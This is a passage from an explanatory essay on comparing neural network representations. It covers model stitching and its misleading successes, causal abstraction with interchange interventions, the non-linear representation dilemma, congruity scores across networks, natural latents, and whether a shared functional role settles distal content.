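where s is the stitch. She freezes everything except the stitch, trains it on the task, and compares the joined network's accuracy with the receiver's own. If the joined network does at least as well, the two networks count as compatible at that layer. The stitch is usually linear, so that it can't do much of the work itself.

One argument for stitching is that scores such as CKA don't measure how a network uses its activations. According to *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024), such scores can fail to detect changes that strongly affect a network's predictions and can be sensitive to differences that don't affect them. In 2021, Yamini Bansal and colleagues argued that two networks with the same architecture but very different internal representations would fail to stitch. If so, a successful stitch would be evidence of similar representations.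 But *Model Stitching* later found unexpectedly high accuracy, even when the stitch ran from a late layer of one network to a much earlier layer of another.

Suppose a researcher uses a stitch to join A's early layers to B's later ones, and trains the stitch so that the joined network estimates damage on B's walls. A's line feature responds to cracks, so the stitch can turn it into B's line feature, and the joined network should do about as well as B. This would show that A's early layers provide information that B's later layers can use. It wouldn't show that A uses the feature to estimate damage, because the researcher has removed the layers in which A would do so.

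### Colours, birdsong and noise

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) showed in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* that even the early layers of two compatible networks can carry very different information. They gave handwritten digits a different coloured background for each digit, such as red for 0 and green for 1, so a network could classify the pictures by shape or by colour. To control which one it learned, they trained some networks on altered pictures. One set had random colours and was labelled by digit, another had random digits and was labelled by colour, and a third had coloured backgrounds but no digits. All the networks were over 98% accurate on the original pictures, where colour and digit matched.

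The researchers used the shape network as the receiver and trained each stitch on the original pictures. The colour networks were compatible with the shape network at all five layers tested, and the joined networks were more accurate than the shape network alone. A defender of stitching could reply that the colour networks' activations might still have contained information about shape.

To rule this out, Smith and colleagues joined a sender trained on plain colours to a receiver trained on grey digits, and used only plain colours to train and test the stitch. They also replaced the sender with random numbers, choosing a random point in the activation space for each class and scattering other points around it. The table shows some of their results, including several with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. "Stylised" pictures are versions of these photographs in which texture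 no longer indicates the category.

| What the sender supplied | What the receiver had learned | Joined at the earliest layer | Joined just before the classifier | Receiver alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain colours | Grey digits | 100% | 100% | 99.0% |
| Clusters of random numbers | ImageNet photographs | 4.8% | 100% | 76.1% |
| Photographs from ten ImageNet categories | Songs of ten kinds of bird | 15.4% | 88.4% | 78.0% |
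| ImageNet photographs | Stylised pictures | 58.4% | 74.3% | 60.2% |
| Stylised pictures | ImageNet photographs | 10.6% | 49.2% | 76.1% |

The last column gives the receiver's accuracy on its own task, except that the network trained on stylised pictures was scored on ordinary photographs.

Smith and colleagues think these networks could be joined largely because their responses form well-separated clusters. If the centres of ten clusters are linearly independent, some linear map will send them to any ten points. It can send the cluster for red to where the receiving network represents zeros, or equally well to where it represents ones. Smith and colleagues similarly stitched a network to itself with every label shifted by one, so that the joined network classified a picture of a 7 as an 8. This worked well, especially in the later layers. Accuracy fell when they spread out the clusters of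 random numbers, which made the classes harder to separate.

The labels used to train the stitch therefore determine which class in the sender is paired with which class in the receiver, and neither network needs to have represented that pairing beforehand. In the noise and birdsong experiments, those labels came from a different task than the receiver's, which is not how researchers normally use stitching. The first colour experiment followed the normal procedure, so it is more relevant to published results, although it can't rule out leftover information about shape.

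Failed stitches are hard to interpret too. The network trained on stylised pictures couldn't match the ImageNet receiver's accuracy at any layer. Perhaps no linear map would have worked, or one would have but training didn't find it, or the sender didn't separate the categories well enough.

*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) attributes the misleading successes to stitching's insensitivity to invariances, the changes to an input that leave a network's response the same. It argues that training a stitch only to produce the right output is too lenient a test, while training it to copy the receiver's activations at the stitch penalises differences that would have no effect in later layers. It instead trains the joined network to reproduce the receiver's activations from the stitch up to the second-to-last layer. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation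 Alignment* (2025) suggests stitching from an untrained network as a simpler control, to measure how much the stitch learns by itself.

A cue-conflict test would also help. The shape network should output 7 when shown a 7 on a red background. If the joined network outputs 0, it is relying on colour, even if it was accurate when the two cues agreed.

### Swapping parts of a computation

A researcher can stitch two networks without any hypothesis about what the shared part does. To use causal abstraction, she first writes down an algorithm, then tests whether changing the network's internal states affects the network's output the way changing the algorithm's variables would affect the algorithm's output.

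Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate this with a task from psychology. Someone sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether both pairs show the same relation. Two diamonds followed by two smiling faces get the answer "yes", because both pairs match. Two mismatched pairs also get "yes", and one matching pair with one mismatched pair gets "no". If we code each object as 0 or 1, one algorithm for the task is:

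- B₁ = 1 if x₁ = x₂, and 0 otherwise.
- B₂ = 1 if x₃ = x₄, and 0 otherwise.
- C = 1 ("yes") if B₁ = B₂, and 0 ("no") otherwise.

A simplified version of their example network has four hidden units, with the values max(0, x₁ − x₂), max(0, x₂ − x₁), max(0, x₃ − x₄) and max(0, x₄ − x₃). The later layers add the first two values, add the last two, and output 1 if the totals are equal. We want to know whether the first two units perform the same function as B₁.

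In an interchange intervention, we run the network on one input but set some of its units to the values they have on another. For the input (1, 1, 0, 1), the hidden units are (0, 0, 0, 1). The totals are 0 and 1, so the answer is 0. For the input (1, 0, 1, 1), the hidden units are (1, 0, 0, 0). If we copy the first two of these values into the first run, its hidden units become (1, 0, 0, 1). Both totals are now 1, so the answer changes to 1.

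The algorithm predicts this change because copying B₁ from the second input into the first makes B₁ and B₂ both 0, so C becomes 1. Researchers repeat the procedure for many pairs of inputs. The interchange-intervention accuracy is the proportion of cases in which the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

The network's ordinary answers aren't enough to identify this algorithm. Because each object has only two possible values, an algorithm that compares x₁ with x₃ and x₂ with x₄ would give the same answers as this one on all 16 inputs. But the hidden units can't be comparing x₁ with x₃, because all four units are 0 for both (0, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), and x₁ equals x₃ only in the first.

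In general, causal abstraction requires that

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)),

where L is the network, H is the algorithm, i is an intervention on the network, and ω(i) is the matching intervention on the algorithm. The map τ translates the network's states into the algorithm's. If we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result, we should get what the algorithm gives after the matching intervention.

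Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own units. In earlier work, Geiger and others studied a network trained on the matching task and found no group of units that played the role of B₁ or B₂, but they found both variables after rotating the activation space. Geiger and colleagues therefore say that a network implements an algorithm if the relation holds after some permitted redescription of its activations, such as a rotation.

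No algorithm with a single output could describe both A and B, because their line features affect different estimates.

### From role to content

Geiger and colleagues argue that an internal state can get its content from its role in an algorithm. If x₃ and x₄ represent the expressions on two faces, the units that play the role of B₂ represent whether the expressions match. These units meet Harding's three conditions because they carry this information, the network uses it, and they can misrepresent it. For example, an intervention could set them to the value for a mismatch when both faces are smiling.

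This account assumes that the inputs and outputs already have contents, and Geiger and colleagues explicitly leave open how they get them. For a network that receives only pixels, the dispute over whether content is distal or proximal begins with that question.

Errors that a network makes without any intervention are also hard to interpret. Suppose a trained network wrongly treats one particular mismatched pair as a match. If the relevant units represent "these two match", they have misrepresented the pair. But an algorithm with a variable for "these two match, or they are that particular pair" describes the network perfectly, which is the disjunction problem again. To say that the network made an error, we need a reason to prefer the first algorithm, which fits slightly worse. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the first algorithm may be simpler and predict more, or that the larger system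 may tend to correct such errors, as in Buckner's theory.

### Aligning any network with any algorithm

The result of such a test depends heavily on which redescriptions are permitted. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if every reversible map is allowed, any network that solves a task implements any algorithm for it. The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, that every layer preserves all the information about the input, and that every layer has, for each possible output, some activation that leads to it. It also assumes that the network is large enough to accommodate the algorithm's steps in order.

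The result holds under these conditions because, if a layer preserves the whole input, a sufficiently flexible map can calculate any variable the algorithm needs from that layer's activations. After an intervention, the map can also select an activation that makes the network give the answer the algorithm requires. The map may therefore be doing the calculation that the researcher attributes to the network.

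Sutter and colleagues found that this can happen in practice. On a version of the matching task, flexible maps reached over 80% interchange-intervention accuracy in a network with random weights. They also tested Pythia language models on sentences such as "Ann and Bob found a map. Bob gave it to", where the model should continue with "Ann". The algorithm they tried to align with the models had one internal variable, which recorded whether the first or second name was repeated. A flexible map aligned this algorithm perfectly with randomly initialised models of every size tested. It also aligned the algorithm, less accurately, with the two smallest trained models, which had never learned the task.

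One possible restriction is to allow only linear maps. In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, a linear map's accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own and came close to perfect only once the model was fully trained. This makes linear maps look more trustworthy, but Sutter and colleagues couldn't support that intuition with a formal argument. Linear maps could also miss information that some networks encode non-linearly. Researchers could instead weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, but nobody has a principled way to set that trade-off.

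A more promising restriction is to require the map to work on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues tested the flexible map on names it hadn't been trained on, its accuracy was low, apparently because it had learned something specific to the training names. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can learn it. For an algorithm that copied the first object before comparing anything, even the flexible maps' accuracy stayed at about 50%.

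Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem. They think even a contrived map shows how to control the network in the algorithm's terms, which is enough for the network to implement the algorithm in a minimal sense. But they deny that every implementation gives a good explanation. When we say that a child solves the matching task by comparing relations, we expect her to succeed with pairs of arrows as well as pairs of faces. If she fails, her internal state represented sameness only within a limited domain. They cite Jing Huang and colleagues, who used linear maps to locate variables in language models and found that these variables helped predict whether the models would handle unfamiliar versions of a task, such as prices in a different currency.

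### Comparing algorithms without stating them

For complex tasks, researchers may not be able to propose a plausible algorithm to test. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) try to determine whether two networks use the same algorithm without first identifying it. They define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

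Nobody can examine every such network, so Sun and Toneva create a sample by finding parts of each network that don't affect its performance on the task and altering or removing some of them. The resulting variants should still use the same algorithm. In each of n rounds, they compare the distance between two variants of the first network with the distance between a variant of the first and a variant of the second. They then repeat the comparison starting from the second network. The distance depends on how well a linear map can turn one variant's activations into the other's, in both directions.

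The score, called congruity, is 1 − |s/n − 1|, where n is the number of rounds and s is the number of comparisons in which the two variants of the same network were at least as close. With 10 rounds, there are 20 comparisons. If variants of the same network are closer in all 20, the score is 0. If they are closer in 10, as we would expect when the networks can't be told apart, the score is 1. If they are closer in 15, the score is 0.5.

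Their first experiment used a task with known algorithms, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms, but only 0.01 between sorting and counting.

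In the second experiment, models completed sentences about two people. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 models solve this task one way and Pythia models another. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, although two of the Pythia models resembled some GPT-2 models more than expected. These averages fit the earlier studies, but the models in each family also share their training data and much of their design, either of which could make their activations similar even if their algorithms differed. The first experiment is therefore better evidence that the method detects algorithms.

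A third experiment compared GPT-2's ordinary next-word predictions with its performance on naming parts of speech. Congruity was 0.48 over all predictions. It was higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, which might depend more on grammar than on meaning. This result is only suggestive because there was no known answer to check it against.

The parts a researcher chooses to alter determine how detailed an algorithm the method compares. If one network sorts a list in ascending order and another in descending order, whether they use the same algorithm depends on how finely we describe it. Sun and Toneva also prove upper and lower limits on how different two interpretations can be, based on the distance between the networks' activations. But the upper limit grows with the variety of networks that could implement each interpretation, so it is least informative for very general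 descriptions. Even with a high score, the researcher still has to interpret one of the networks to learn what the shared algorithm is, though she can choose the smaller one.

The method assumes the two networks give similar outputs on the same task. A and B estimate different things, so a researcher would first have to find a task they share or train both on one.

### When one agent's variables translate into another's

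In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask a related question about two agents that predict the same observations but may explain them differently. Each agent's model explains observations using latent variables, which the agent does not observe directly. The question is when one agent's latent variable must be a function of the other's, so that anyone who knows the second can work out the first.

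Suppose the observations are the upper half of a photograph, X₁, and the lower half, X₂. A latent variable Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- Once we know Λ, neither half gives any further information about the other: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- Either half alone is enough to work out Λ: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

For example, suppose that whenever a photograph contains a thin dark line, the line runs through both halves, and everything else varies independently between the halves. Then the presence of a line is a natural latent variable.

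According to the theorem, if the first agent's variable is natural and the second agent's variable also makes the two halves independent, then the first variable is a function of the second. To see why, suppose some value of the second variable leaves a 50% chance of a line. Since the halves are independent given that value, there would be a 50% chance that only one of them indicates a line. But this never happens, so each value of the second variable must determine whether there is a line.

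Wentworth and Lorell show that these conditions are exactly the ones that guarantee translation. Some sets of observations have no natural latent variable, and in the interesting cases the conditions usually hold only approximately. For instance, the second condition would hold only approximately if a faint line were sometimes visible in only one half.

The theorem assumes that both agents assign the same probabilities to the observations, which networks trained in different environments generally won't do. Suppose that on A's walls, the upper half of a photograph shows a cable exactly when the lower half shows a line. A variable for "a cable with its line" can then be read from either half. On B's walls, a crack can make a line in the lower half with no cable above it, so the two halves give different values. A's variable has no definite value there, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that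 B has a counterpart for it.

Part of the argument still holds as long as the two ways of reading the first agent's variable also agree in the second agent's environment, and the second agent's variable makes the observations independent there. For example, if lines run through both halves on both sets of walls, A's variable for lines can still be a function of B's, even though lines are more common on one set than the other. This result is about ideal probabilistic models, so a researcher would have to check whether a real network's features come close to meeting the conditions.

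### Whether the same role means the same distal content

The twin networks, which have identical weights but whose training photographs had different causes, would pass all these tests. A researcher could join them at any layer without losing accuracy, even if the stitch left the activations unchanged. Every interchange intervention would have the same effect in both, their expected congruity would be 1, and every variable in one would translate perfectly into the other.

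If two features play the same role, that alone can therefore show only that they share internal content, and it can't settle the dispute among Burge, Segal and Egan over what the twins' features represent.

A feature's role in a network can help establish its distal content when we already know what the network's inputs or outputs are about. Suppose two networks learn to estimate structural damage from photographs, one from brick walls and the other from concrete, using measurements taken at the walls as feedback. If interchange interventions show that their line features contribute to the estimate in the same way, including on new walls, we have good reason to assign both features the content "crack". Both networks' outputs are about structural damage, and the shared role connects each feature to that damage.

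The twin networks lack this common reference point. Their outputs are numerically identical, but an output of 1 could mean "shadow" in one network's training labels and "crack" in the other's. A researcher would have to find out what people were recording when they labelled the photographs to discover the difference.
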